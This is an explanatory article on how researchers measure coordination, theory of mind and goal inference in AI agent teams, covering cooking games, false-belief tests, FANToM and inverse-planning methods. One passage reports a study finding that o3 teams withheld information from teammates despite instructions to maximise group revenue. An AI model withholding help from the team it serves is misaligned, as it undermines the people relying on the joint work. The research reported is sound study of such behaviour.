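# Measuring how well AI agents coordinate: theory of mind, goal inference and joint action on teams

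## What is coordination, and why is a team's score a poor measure of it?

In artificial intelligence research, coordination means that several agents with a shared task fit their actions together. An AI agent today is usually a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text, inside a scaffold of prompts, memory, tools and control code that lets the model act and see the results. Developers increasingly run such agents in teams, for instance to write software, and researchers have built tests of how well the teams work. Most of these tests use an outcome metric, which measures the end result by tasks completed, points won or time taken, for example. A process metric scores the agents' behavior during the task, such as whether an agent asked for what it needed and whether its partner understood and answered.

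### Two cooks in a divided kitchen

Many of the tests use a cooking game. In a simplified version, two agents make onion soup by putting three onions in a pot, waiting for the soup to cook, fetching a dish and carrying the soup to the serving hatch. A long counter divides the room, and the agents can pass things over it. One agent, the pantry cook, sees the onions and the dishes. The other, the stove cook, sees the pots and the hatch. Both see the counter. Each therefore has private information, meaning facts that some members of a team have and others lack. For example, only the pantry cook knows that the onions are running out, and only the stove cook knows that the pot already holds two.

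Now the stove cook comes to the counter and stands there with empty hands. To respond well, the pantry cook has to know what its partner knows. The stove cook cannot see the pantry, so it needs a warning about the onions. The pantry cook also has to work out what its partner is trying to do, which researchers call goal inference. Empty hands at the counter may mean that the pot needs an onion, or that the soup is ready and needs a dish. Finally, the pantry cook has to fit its actions to its partner's plan by putting down the right object while the counter has room for it. An agent can have some of these abilities without the others. For example, it might describe its partner's situation perfectly and then block the counter with a third dish. Researchers therefore distinguish literal theory of mind (giving the right answer about another agent's mind) from functional theory of mind (choosing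 actions that suit the particular partner).

### Theory of mind

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, knowledge, goals and intentions to others and to use these to predict their behaviour. The term comes from Premack and Woodruff (1978), who called this system of inferences a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly and the inferences can be used to make predictions. They showed a chimpanzee, Sarah, videotapes of a person struggling to reach bananas, then offered her two photographs, one of which showed a solution. She chose correctly in 21 of 24 trials. Premack and Woodruff acknowledged that this experiment alone could not settle whether Sarah attributed mental states to the person, since she might have been completing a familiar sequence or picking what she would have done herself.

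According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, their question prompted psychologists to ask when children acquire a theory of mind. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner devised the classic test in 1983. A child watches a character put an object in one place and leave. Somebody moves the object, and the child has to say where the character will look for it. The test requires a false belief because people can often predict what someone will do just by looking at the world, a point Bloom and German (2000) trace to the philosopher Daniel Dennett. If the chocolate is in the basket, a hungry person will probably go to the basket, and an observer can predict this without thinking about beliefs. Tests of teams have the same problem. When both cooks see the whole kitchen, an agent that ignores its partner's mind will still often predict its partner's actions correctly.

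Researchers grade theory of mind by its depth of nesting, or order. An order-0 agent ignores its partner's mind. An order-1 agent models its partner as order 0, and might reason that the pot is short of an onion, so the stove cook will come for one. An order-2 agent models its partner as order 1, and might reason that the stove cook expects a delivery and so will stay where it is. Premack and Woodruff thought that people become uncomfortable at about four levels of nesting.

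Researchers disagree about whether a machine that passes such tests has a theory of mind in the human sense. In *ToM4AI 2026*, the proceedings of a workshop on the subject, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026) describe a "ravine" between scientific and engineering views of what theory of mind is. Researchers can run team tests without settling this, because the tests record only what agents reply and do.

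### Two teams with the same score

Suppose that two teams each serve 80 of 100 orders, in a kitchen where either cook can reach everything. The numbers below are invented.

| Orders served out of 100 | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooks together | 80 | 80 |
| First cook alone | 79 | 12 |
| Second cook alone | 6 | 9 |
| First cook with an unfamiliar partner | 80 | 45 |

Team A's score comes mostly from one skilled cook. In Team B each cook depends on the other, and the last row suggests that part of their success rests on habits that a newcomer does not share. Team B is not necessarily the better team, since a restaurant with one excellent cook has no reason to want its cooks to hand each other more ingredients. But it would be a serious mistake to treat Team A's score of 80 as evidence of as much coordination as Team B's, and the mistake would show once there were more orders than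 one cook could handle.

Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Helping Whom?*, found nearly this pattern in Overcooked, the game on which the example is based. Their agents had learned by trial and reward and were not language models. They counted an exchange as constructive only if one agent's action made a later action by the other possible, the object involved ended up serving the team's goal, and the two agents were not just passing it back and forth. In a kitchen where one cook could do everything, two types of agent, COLE and HSP, each earned 120 points when paired with a copy of itself. The COLE pairs averaged 10.23 constructive exchanges, compared with 1.82 for the HSP pairs.

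In a second kitchen, the cooks had to pass things to each other, and the score was a much better guide to coordination. When humans played with the agents, the correlation between points and constructive exchanges was 0.81 in this kitchen and 0.19 in the one where passing was optional. So whether an outcome score measures coordination depends largely on the design of the task. Both players could see the whole room, though, so these results are about how well their plans fit together and provide little evidence about coordination when players have private information.

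### What else goes into the score

Besides individual skill and the option of working alone, a team's score mixes in luck, extra attempts and the scaffold.

Luck can substantially change a team's score on a small test. If a team's true success rate is 60% and it tries 20 tasks, the standard deviation of its score is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 20), or about 11 percentage points, so scores of 50% and 70% are both unsurprising. Teams can be even less consistent than single agents, because small variations in one agent's output cascade through later exchanges, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out.

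A team can outscore a single agent without coordinating, simply because it makes more attempts. If one agent solves 40% of tasks on the first try, two such agents that never communicate will solve 1 − 0.6² = 64%, and three will solve 78%, provided that their errors are independent and some check picks out the right answer. Zhang (2026) makes the general point in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* that task success alone can't distinguish a system that launches more agents in parallel from one that has learned to assign credit and divide work better.

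*Theory of Mind for Multi-Agent Collaboration via Large Language Models* (Li, Chong and colleagues, 2023) provides an early example of the scaffold's effect. Three agents running GPT-4, a leading model of that year, searched rooms for bombs and defused them. They carried different wire cutters, and each saw the contents of only its own room. The teams earned the full 90 points in every trial and took 28.3 rounds on average. When each agent also kept a written summary of its beliefs about the task, the score stayed at 90 and the average fell to 12.3 rounds. The experiment was small, with three trials per condition. Still, an evaluator comparing only points would have missed the improvement, and one comparing speed might have credited it to the model, which was the same throughout, rather than to the prompt.

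### Controls that separate the causes

Researchers pull these influences apart by changing one part of the team at a time.

| Control | What the comparison separates |
|---|---|
| One agent works alone | Teamwork from individual skill |
| All agents get all the information | Trouble with sharing facts from trouble with the task itself |
| Agents cannot communicate | The effect of messages from what the agents would have managed anyway |
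| A simple rule-based program plays the partner | The tested agent's contribution from its partner's |
| A different partner takes over | General ability from habits that suit one partner |

Evaluators still need repeated runs to account for luck. The comparison with a lone agent is fair only if that agent gets a similar number of attempts and a comparable scaffold.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, combined the first two controls. They gave one agent a whole puzzle, then gave two copies of the same model half of the facts each and let them talk. The "tax" is the lone agent's score minus the pair's, so if the lone agent scores 0.90 and the pair 0.60, the tax is 0.30. Across 32 puzzles and 11 models, the weakest models lost roughly half of their solo success when paired, and stronger models lost less. The lone agent could revise its answer once, while the pair could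 exchange up to 50 rounds of messages, so the pairs are unlikely to have scored lower because they had too few attempts. Adding four instructions to the prompt (to stick to stated facts, question the partner, combine both views and recheck the answer) recovered about 38% of the loss, so some of the loss was due to the scaffold rather than a limit of the models. Testing a pair in which both agents see all the facts would show how much of the remaining loss comes from dividing the information and how much from having to agree.

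Changing the partner can affect a score more than most differences between models do. In the same experiments, GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, averaged 0.35 with a copy of itself and 0.73 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Biswas and colleagues saw scores fall when they paired agents with a scripted partner that kept placing onions on the counter for the other cook to use. HSP had earned 120 points with a copy of itself in that kitchen but earned none with the scripted partner. COLE earned 36 and left about 89% of the partner's offers unused.

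A control of this kind can also help to separate coordination capability from cooperative disposition. Capability is how well an agent can fit its actions to those of others when it tries to, and disposition is whether it tends to use that capability for the team and the people it serves. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) put ten copies of one model in a game where every task required pieces of information that other agents held. The agents were told to maximise the group's revenue, and they lost nothing by sending a piece. A simple program that requested everything it lacked, sent whatever others requested and submitted finished work at once completed about 204 tasks. Teams of OpenAI's o3 completed 17% as many, and teams of the weaker o3-mini completed 50% as many.

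The researchers then automated one side of the exchange at a time. o3 teams rose to 95% of the ceiling when a program answered every request, so the model could ask for information and use it. They stayed at 15% when a program made the requests and o3 only had to answer them. Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3 was withholding information. The o3-mini results are harder to interpret. The model answered 95% of requests in ordinary runs, yet its teams fell from 50% to 17% of the ceiling when a program made the requests. A fixed reluctance to help would not produce that drop, and the automatic requests may have changed the behaviour that the researchers wanted to isolate.

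### How far evaluation has moved

*Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of language-model agents, reports that evaluation of single agents has shifted from outcomes alone towards signals such as action sequences, completed subgoals and execution records. Its account of team benchmarks is shorter. The clearest process measure in that account comes from MultiAgentBench, which scores milestones reached during a task and compares communication structures.

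Other work from 2026 suggests that the shift has been limited for teams. Zhang checked whether benchmarks measured task success, efficiency gained by working in parallel, quality of collaboration, and the overhead of messages and delegation. In a hand-picked collection of 84 works, current to May, most benchmarks reported only success, and no openly available one covered all four. *CollabBench* (2026) finds that most game-based tests also rely on scores and success rates, and *When Agents Coordinate* (2026), published in August, says that researchers judge language-model teams by their outputs "almost without exception". Some newer benchmarks measure more. *Silo-Bench* (2026), for example, reports how much text agents generate and the messages they pass, as well as the share of agents with the right answer.

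Process metrics need careful reading too. *AgentWorld* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests teams of 3 to 20 agents in an online role-playing game, partly because a team can succeed while one agent does everything and the others idle. The metric works backwards from the action that achieved the goal, and a language model judges which earlier actions made it possible. The score is the share of all actions that contributed. Gemini 3 Flash, the best of four smaller models, completed 52% of the tasks with an average share of 0.32, which Shu and colleagues take to mean that less than a third of what the agents did was useful.

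But a failed task counts as zero by definition, however well the agents worked together before it failed. If the average covers all tasks, dividing it (0.32) by the success rate (0.52) gives a share of about 0.62 in the tasks that succeeded. The same calculation gives 0.65 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.57 for GPT-5 Mini and 0.63 for DeepSeek R1-70B, even though the last completed only 20% of the tasks. Most of the difference between the models on this process metric therefore comes from their success rates. Reporting the share for successful runs separately would distinguish it from the success rate.

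## Can models say what a teammate knows or believes?

The most direct test of theory of mind is to give a model a story or conversation and ask what somebody in it knows or believes. These questions measure literal theory of mind. They are easy to run and mark, but they don't show whether a model would use its answer when it acts.

### A false-belief item and eight changes to it

*Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) starts from test items that Michal Kosinski had given to language models. In one of them, a bag full of popcorn is labeled "chocolate". Sam has never seen the bag, cannot see inside it, and reads the label. The model completes two sentences about her. In the first, Sam opens the bag and looks inside, and the right word is "popcorn". The second begins "She believes that the bag is full of", and the right word is "chocolate".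 A model can't get both right by only repeating the label or only tracking what is in the bag. GPT-3.5 gave the right word a probability of at least 99% in both sentences. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) reports that GPT-4 later solved 75% of Kosinski's items, about as many as six-year-old children do.

A model could also pass by learning that the character in stories like this is always wrong. Ullman therefore changed the story so that the character should no longer be fooled. He did the same with a second story, in which John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves the cat to a box.

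| Change to the story | Probability GPT-3.5 gave to the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| The popcorn bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% |
| A friend whom Sam believes has told her it is popcorn | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | 94% |
| The cat is on the containers, not in them | 97% |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | 97% |
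| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99% |

Ullman argues that such failures should count for more than a high average. If a machine answers a hundred small multiplications correctly but fails completely on 213 × 261, it has probably memorised answers instead of learning to multiply. This argument seems right about robustness but is weaker as a diagnosis. As Ullman acknowledges, a model might fail the sixth item because it has a poor grasp of "in" and "on". Two years later, he and his co-authors warned that altering items can make a test measure general reasoning more and theory of mind less.

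Models have improved a great deal since. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) wrote new items on Ullman's principles, in case newer models had seen the originals in training. They tested GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok 3 mini, all of which write out reasoning before they answer. The models solved most of the items, but only GPT-5 got at least half marks on the transparent containers, and every model scored zero when "in" was changed to "on". In one of the "on" items, Adu leaves a flower on a chest and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. In its reasoning, Claude classified this as a "classic false belief task" and concluded that Adu would look on the chest, although the flower was now in plain view. De Haan and colleagues suggest that the models cannot picture the scene. The wording may also have contributed to the errors, since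 Adu could well head for the chest before glancing around. The results show that the weakness exists, but there were too few items to tell how common it is.

### FANToM: a conversation with somebody missing

Teammates learn most of what they know about each other from conversation, but people rarely say who missed what. *FANToM* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2023) tests models on 256 conversations, written by a language model, in which people come and go. In one, Kailey leaves to get coffee. While she is away, Linda tells David and Sally that her dog is a golden retriever. Nobody repeats the breed after Kailey comes back. The model being tested reads the whole conversation and then answers six types of question.

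| Form of question | Right answer |
|---|---|
| What breed would Kailey think Linda's dog is? (in the model's own words) | She does not know |
| The same question with two options | She does not know |
| Who can answer the question "What breed is Linda's dog?" | Linda, David, Sally |
| Can this person answer it? (once for each person) | Yes for those three, no for Kailey |
| Who knows that Linda has a golden retriever? | Linda, David, Sally |
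| Does this person know it? (once for each person) | Yes for those three, no for Kailey |

All six questions depend on who was there when Linda mentioned the breed. A model that has worked this out should get them all right, but one that relies on cues in the wording will get only some right. Kim and colleagues call the second pattern "illusory" theory of mind. The strictest score they use to compare models with people, called "All", leaves out the free-form question and gives credit only if every other answer about the same fact is right.

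In 2023, GPT-4 chose the right belief from two options 73% of the time, but it listed the right people in fewer than 40% of cases, and its All score was 12.3%. Asking it to think step by step raised the All score to 26.6%. People scored 87.5%. They got 94% of the belief questions and 91% of each kind of list right, so if their errors had been independent, only about 77% of their sets would have been fully correct. Their mistakes therefore clustered in the same conversations, as you would expect if someone misread a conversation once and then answered consistently.

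### Where newer models stand

Some reasoning models did better. In results that de Haan and colleagues collected from a 2025 paper, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 44.4% when it had to get every form right, and DeepSeek R1 scored 37.9%. GPT-4o scored 11.1%, and o3-mini never scored above 2%.

An informal rerun in 2026 tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro on 174 of the benchmark's 870 question sets, sampled to keep the original mix of difficulty and length. All four scored above 60% on the All measure, and GPT-5.5 reached 67.4%. They still did better on two-option belief questions than on questions that asked for a list. Some errors were the classic mistake of assuming that a latecomer knew what was said before they arrived. Other errors came from too much caution, such as leaving a person off a list because nobody had explicitly said that the person knew.

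The 2023 human score used for comparison in the rerun is a rough benchmark. It comes from eleven student volunteers who answered 32 sets, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 72% to 95%. They also skipped the yes/no questions, which gave them fewer chances to make mistakes. In the rerun, a small language model replaced the original automatic marking, so part of the rise since 2023 may come from the change in marking. Some items are also faulty. In one conversation, Collin greets Nina as if she were Elena, who had heard his story earlier. The model answered that Collin thinks Nina knows the story, which is a reasonable reading, but this was marked wrong. There was probably still a gap between these models and people, but its size is uncertain, and developers have since released stronger models.

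FANToM scores from different papers are also hard to compare because the papers score the test differently. GPT-4o's 11.1% is for getting every form of a question right. Its average over separate questions was 45.3% in *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (Yi, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). The smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 75.3% in *Jev-ToM* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which used only questions with two options, where guessing earns 50%.

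To find out why models fail, Yi and colleagues had a model turn each story into a list of events, used an ordinary program to work out the consequences, and gave the program's record back to the model with the question. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average on FANToM rose from 40.5% to 79.3%. Yi and colleagues conclude that models fail the test mainly because they misread the story or lose track of events, not because they reason poorly about beliefs. The FANToM result does not fully support this, because the program's record includes who heard each remark, which is very nearly the answer to "Who knows this?" On two other tests, built around household scenes, they inspected 40 of the errors that GPT-4o still made with the program's help. In 27 of them, the record was correct but the model drew the wrong conclusion from it.

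### Leaked items, surface cues and answer formats

Old psychology tests are all over the internet, so a model may have seen the answers. To address this, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) wrote 2,860 new multiple-choice questions for *ToMBench*, covering 31 abilities such as taking a hint, spotting a lie and noticing a faux pas. GPT-4 scored 75.3% overall and a group of 20 graduate students scored 85.4%, but GPT-4 beat the students on the false-belief questions. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the many published examples and the fixed template of the stories, so a newly worded question can still be familiar to a model.

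Published questions can also become less reliable as tests over time. Hu and colleagues point out that companies may use them to update their models, which then look more sophisticated but work the same way as before. Results on FANToM suggest that training on a test's format can raise scores a lot. In 2023, a small model that Kim and colleagues had trained on other FANToM conversations reached an All score of 53.7%, over four times GPT-4's. On a 730-question part of ToMBench, Chung and colleagues found little sign of inflated scores among cheaper recent models, though they did not test the strongest ones. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 73.8%, slightly less than the 75.1% of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023.

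Better controls address some of the other objections. Kim and colleagues wrote wrong answers that shared more words with the conversation than the right answers did, so that matching words would lead a model to a wrong answer. Chen and colleagues shuffled the options five times for most models and took the most common choice, but ran GPT-4 only once because it had answered consistently in a pilot. Such checks are worthwhile because an accidental double space in one of Ullman's prompts changed GPT-3.5's answer from "popcorn" to "chocolate".

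Ruling out that models recognise the genre is harder. De Haan and colleagues collected results that include tests on reworded object-moving stories, in some of which the character's belief is true. When o3-mini's reasoning effort went from low to high, its accuracy on false beliefs rose from 62.5% to 99.5%, but its accuracy on true beliefs fell from 65.5% to 28.5%, leaving the average at 64%. Testing only false beliefs would have suggested near-perfect theory of mind, when the model may mostly have learned to expect people to be mistaken. Not every model showed this trade-off, but it is a strong reason to include true-belief items.

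The form of the answers can also matter. Chung and colleagues attached a written reason to each option for Jev, a model that selects among given options. On questions it had previously answered correctly, Jev scored 99.0% when each reason accompanied its own answer and 25.3% when the reasons were swapped. The swap gave the wrong answer a good reason, and Jev may have been choosing the reason, so the drop is less serious than it looks.

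Evidence from models' internal activity suggests that they do more than recall answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes an experiment on two small models in which researchers could use this activity to distinguish a character's belief from the true state of the world. Altering the activity changed the models' answers. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) found components that respond when a representation no longer matches the world. The same components respond to an outdated photograph, where there is no mind to reason about. Whether this counts against the models depends on whether they are expected to match people's answers or the way people reach them, a distinction Hu and colleagues draw. A mechanism that isn't specific to minds would be enough for predicting a teammate, provided it is reliable.

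However carefully researchers write the items, all these tests let the model read the whole story from outside. But a teammate knows only its own part of the story, and must work out what it and the others have missed.

### Questions set beside play

Agashe, Fan and colleagues (2023) brought the questions closer to teamwork in *LLM-Coordination*. They picked 66 situations by hand from four cooperative games and wrote three questions about each, 198 in all. The first asks about the environment, such as how many more onions a pot needs. The second asks what the partner intends or needs to know. The third asks for the best next action, which they call joint planning.

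Many situations come from Hanabi, a card game in which players see their partner's cards but not their own. Together they build a sequence from 1 to 5 in each of five colours, and they can give a limited number of hints about colour or number. In one item, no cards have been played yet, so any 1 is playable. Bob holds a red 3, a white 1, a green 3, a white 4 and a blue 4, and knows nothing about them. Which hint will get him to play a card? The answer is "rank 1", which marks only the white 1. "White" would also mark the white 4 and leave him guessing which to play.

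The version published in 2025 reports results for models up to GPT-4o. GPT-4 Turbo, the best of them, answered over 80% of the environment questions correctly. Scores were generally lower on the partner questions, although GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o both did well. On joint planning, even the best model scored below 40%, and some open models did worse than random guessing. Part of the drop may come from the format, because the sample environment questions offer three or five options, while a Hanabi player can have 16 possible moves.

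Agashe and colleagues also had the models play the games. The table gives GPT-4 Turbo's results when it played with a copy of itself.

| Game | GPT-4 Turbo | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Overcooked, five kitchens | 140 to 260 points | Beat programs trained on the game in three kitchens |
| Hanabi | 13.3 of 25 points | Trained programs: about 24 |
| CollabCapture (corner a thief) | Succeeded every time | Simple greedy program: 50% |
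| CollabEscape (repair generators and flee) | Succeeded 83% of the time | Simple greedy program: 0% |

Results were by far the weakest in Hanabi, where each player has private information, though the scaffold still helped a good deal. It worked out which cards were playable, had the model interpret its partner's last move before choosing its own, and had it check each move for fatal errors. Without the interpretation step the score fell to 10.3, and without the check as well it fell to 4.3. In CollabEscape, dropping the interpretation step cut the success rate from 83% to 50%, but each rate comes from six trials, three in each of two set-ups, so the difference is two escapes. The model coped with an unfamiliar partner in Hanabi, scoring 15.0 with a separately trained program. Another trained program scored 11.3 with that partner, down from 23.7 with a copy of itself.

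A model that scored under 40% on joint planning could still match trained programs at Overcooked, because the questions came from deliberately difficult moments and had one right answer each, whereas most moments in the game allow several useful actions and a player can recover from a poor one. Agashe and colleagues report that question scores and game scores rose together across models, and that scores on the partner questions were strongly related to success in Hanabi. But they tested only four models, and with so few a correlation must exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Stronger models also tend to be better at everything, so the correlation doesn't show how much reasoning about the partner contributes.

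## Can agents work out a teammate's goal from what it does?

Teammates often act without announcing their goals. When the stove cook walks to the counter with empty hands, the pantry cook has to guess why, using only the walk and its own knowledge of the kitchen. Psychologists and computer scientists have a standard account of how an observer can infer a goal from such evidence, and it also explains many of the mistakes observers make.

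### Planning run backwards

A planner starts from a goal and works out actions. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, treat goal inference as the reverse. For each possible goal, the observer asks how likely a reasonably sensible agent with that goal would have been to act as this one did. Bayes' rule turns the answers into probabilities:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

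P(goal) is how likely the goal seemed before the agent acted, and P(goal | actions) is how likely it seems afterwards. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the observer scales the results to add up to 1.

To fill in P(actions | goal), the observer needs a theory of how agents choose. Baker and colleagues assume that they pick better actions more often, but not always:

P(action | goal) ∝ exp(β × value of the action for that goal)

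The value is higher when the action leaves a lower remaining cost to reach the goal. The number β sets how reliably the agent chooses high-value actions. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and at a very high β it almost always takes the best action.

Suppose a cook stands in a corridor with the pot at one end and the serving hatch at the other, and an observer thinks both goals are equally likely. Each step has a reward of −1. A step towards the goal leaves the cook two steps nearer to it than a step away would, so the values of the two actions differ by 2. With β = 1, a cook who wants the pot steps towards it with probability e²/(e² + 1), or about 0.88, and a cook who wants the hatch steps towards the pot with probability 0.12. After seeing one step towards the pot, the observer can therefore infer that the cook wants the pot with probability 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.12) = 0.88. Each further step towards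 the pot multiplies the odds by e², or about 7.4, so after two steps the probability is 0.98.

These numbers depend heavily on β. If the cook is more erratic, with β = 0.5, two steps towards the pot make it only 88% likely that the pot is the goal. An observer that wrongly assumed β = 1 would report 98% in such cases and be right 88% of the time. At β = 0, the steps give no information about the goal.

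AI agents can be hard to read for a similar reason. In *Belief Without Behavior*, Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf (2026) put pairs of simulated agents in scenes where gaze, movement and facial expression could carry information. They tested 13 models, including 11 vision-language models, which take in images as well as text. Most could not produce nonverbal signals that pointed in a coherent direction. Even when the signals were present, the vision-language agents failed to interpret them and react.

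People's judgments seem to roughly match the equations. Baker and colleagues showed 16 people short animations of a dot moving through a maze with three marked goals, and asked how likely each goal was. In some mazes a solid wall blocked the direct way to goal B, and when the dot went around it, people thought goals A and B about equally likely. In others the wall had a gap, and when the dot still went around, people thought B much less likely, because an agent heading for B would have gone through the gap.

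### Detours, mistaken beliefs and help

Suppose the cook takes two steps towards the pot and then one step back. If its goal is fixed, the backward step must be a slip. It cancels one forward step, so the probability that the pot is its goal falls from 0.98 to 0.88. But the cook may have changed its mind. If there is a 25% chance after every step that it picks its goal again, with both ends equally likely, the pot's probability after each of the three steps is 0.88, 0.96 and 0.43, which makes the other end the more likely goal after the backward step.

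Baker and colleagues tested several assumptions about a moving dot's goals against people's ratings of what its goal was. A model with a fixed goal correlated 0.82 with the ratings, a model that allowed a stop along the way 0.93, and a model that allowed changes of goal 0.97. However, a crude rule based only on the dot's last move reached 0.96. In most of the animations, the last move and the whole path pointed to the same goal. The rule failed mainly when the latest moves fit two goals and only the earlier path could distinguish them. A benchmark without such cases would give little reason to prefer an agent that infers goals over one that assumes its partner wants whatever it last moved towards.

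A teammate's mistaken belief does more lasting damage to goal inference, because further observation may not correct the error. Suppose the onions and dishes at opposite ends of the corridor have been swapped, and the observer thinks there is a 10% chance that the cook missed the swap. One step towards the onions now makes it 80% likely that the cook wants onions, and two steps make it 89% likely. More steps can never raise the probability above 90%, because a cook who wants a dish and missed the swap would walk the same way. If the chance of having missed it is 50%, the observer learns nothing about the goal from the walk. An observer that is poor at tracking what its partner knows will therefore also be poor at inferring its goals.

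A goal is even harder to infer when an agent may be helping someone else. *Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) extended inverse planning to social goals, such as helping or hindering somebody who is trying to climb a hill or open a box. In the corridor, suppose the observer starts with three equally likely explanations: the cook wants the pot for itself, it wants the hatch, or it is going to the pot to help a partner who needs something there. After the cook takes one step towards the pot, the probabilities are 0.47, 0.06 and 0.47. More steps will rule out the hatch but never distinguish self-interest from help. The observer would learn more if the partner changed its plans, because a helper would then change course as well.

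### Watching first, then helping

*Watch-And-Help* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2021) introduced a benchmark for this kind of inference, using programs designed for the task rather than language models. An agent called Bob watches a simulated person, Alice, complete a household task. Bob then joins her in a different apartment, where she has the same goal, and helps her reach it as fast as possible. A goal is a list of two to eight conditions with counts, such as two plates and one wine glass on the dinner table. There were 1,011 training tasks and 200 test tasks, and the test goals were combinations Bob had not seen.

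The table shows how well a trained network recognised Alice's goal. Precision is the share of inferred conditions that belonged to the goal, and recall is the share of the goal's conditions that the network inferred.

| What the network received | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| The whole demonstration, as a series of states | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Only the last state | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Alice's actions | 0.99 | 0.99 |
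| The whole demonstration, with goals from two activities mixed | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Nothing (chance) | 0.08 | 0.09 |

The high scores are less impressive than they look because Alice always finished the task in the demonstration. Much of the goal can be inferred from the last state alone, and a list of actions that includes putting plates on a table makes it almost explicit. A teammate usually has to infer the goal before the work is finished. *NOPA* (2023) introduced a harder version, Online Watch-And-Help, in which the helper infers the goal while helping and may be unsure which objects its partner needs, how many, and where they should go.

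The second half of the original test measures whether Bob's help suits Alice's goal. The main score is speedup, the number of steps Alice takes alone divided by the number she takes with Bob, minus 1. Bob's planning program helped when it used the inferred goals, but with random goals it often undid what Alice had just done, and the two came into conflict in 40% of episodes.

Results on the mixed goals show why one score isn't enough. *Watch-And-Help* reports that Alice alone finished 95.4% of these tasks within the 250-step limit. Bob's help saved time on average, with a speedup of 0.21, but lowered her completion rate to 88.6%. Speedup can also arise without goal inference. A Bob that acted at random sometimes helped Alice by opening cupboards, which let her see inside.

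Puig and colleagues also ran 90 trials in which 12 people took Alice's place. The three helpers they tested ranked in the same order as with the simulated Alice, and people's ratings of how well each helper knew the goal and how helpful it was agreed with the objective scores. But a helper with random goals did less harm to people than to the simulated Alice. People noticed the conflict and finished other parts of the task first, while the simulated Alice kept competing over the same objects. The harm from a wrong inference therefore depends partly on how well the partner adapts, and tests with a rigid partner can overstate it.

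### When several goals fit the same actions

An observer who sees everything a teammate does may still be unable to tell its goal, because its actions also depend on its beliefs and abilities. In *Constrained Human-AI Cooperation* (2024), a helper watches a partner with physical limitations and has to infer both what the partner wants to move and what it is unable to do. A partner that walks past a heavy box might not want it, or might want it but be unable to lift it. The helper should leave the box alone in the first case and carry it in the second.

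*MuMA-ToM* (Shi, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tests how models deal with such combinations when two people interact. In one example, John asks Mary where the beer is. She says she saw it on the coffee table, and he finds it there. Mary may have known where the beer was and wanted to help. Or she may have wanted to mislead John but helped him by accident, because she believed the beer was somewhere else.

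Shi and colleagues state some of the hidden causes in the question so that it has a single right answer and can be marked. One question is where Mary is least likely to believe the beer was, if she has been trying to hinder John. The answer is the coffee table. Stating the causes removes a difficulty that real teammates face, since nobody tells them which assumption about their partner to start from.

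The benchmark has 225 simulated household interactions and 900 questions, each with three options. The model has to combine video of part of each interaction with text describing the rest. A third of the questions are about beliefs about the physical world, a third are about whether somebody is helping, hindering or acting independently, and a third are about what one person thinks another person's goal is. Eighteen people answered a sample of 90 questions.

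| | Beliefs | Helping or hindering | Beliefs about goals | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.9% | 94.4% | 87.1% | 93.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 78.9% | 43.9% | 46.9% | 56.4% |
| GPT-4o | 67.9% | 39.6% | 44.4% | 50.6% |
| LIMP | 93.4% | 67.7% | 68.7% | 76.6% |

Guessing would get about 33% of answers right, so these 2024 models were not far above chance on questions about social goals. Shi and colleagues found that most models could handle belief questions that assumed someone was helping, but struggled with those that assumed someone was hindering. The models often failed to tell deliberate hindrance from an attempt to help that went wrong.

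LIMP, in the last row, is the researchers' own method, which uses language models for inverse planning. One model describes the video. For each answer, GPT-4o then lists a possible combination of belief, social goal and belief about the other person's goal, and estimates how likely each observed action and remark would be under that combination. Multiplying the estimates gives the probability of each answer. In one example, an agent puts a potato in the fridge and later tells someone looking for a potato that there is one there. If the agent were trying to hinder that person, this truthful remark would have a probability of about 0.01, so it is strong evidence against hindering.

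LIMP's score fell from 76.6% to 55.3% without the inverse-planning step. Shi and colleagues explain that it is much easier for a language model to produce a lie from a motive than to infer the motive from a lie. Their method therefore has the model reason from motive to lie, then uses Bayes' rule to infer the motive.

Later work complicates this explanation. Yi and colleagues raised GPT-4o's score on MuMA-ToM to above 88% with their event-tracking program. Yet when Shi and colleagues had earlier given GPT-4o a correct list of the actions, it scored only 53.2%. The scores probably differ because the model still has to work out from a list of actions where everything ended up, while the program records this directly. If so, much of GPT-4o's apparent failure to infer motives came from losing track of the scene.

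### Requests that imply a larger plan

People also leave goals unstated when they ask for something. In *Theory of Mind in Action*, Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh (2025) studied this in a grid with walls, coloured doors and matching keys. A simulated person wants a particular gem, moves some distance towards it and makes a request. The agent has to infer which gem the person wants and plan how to help.

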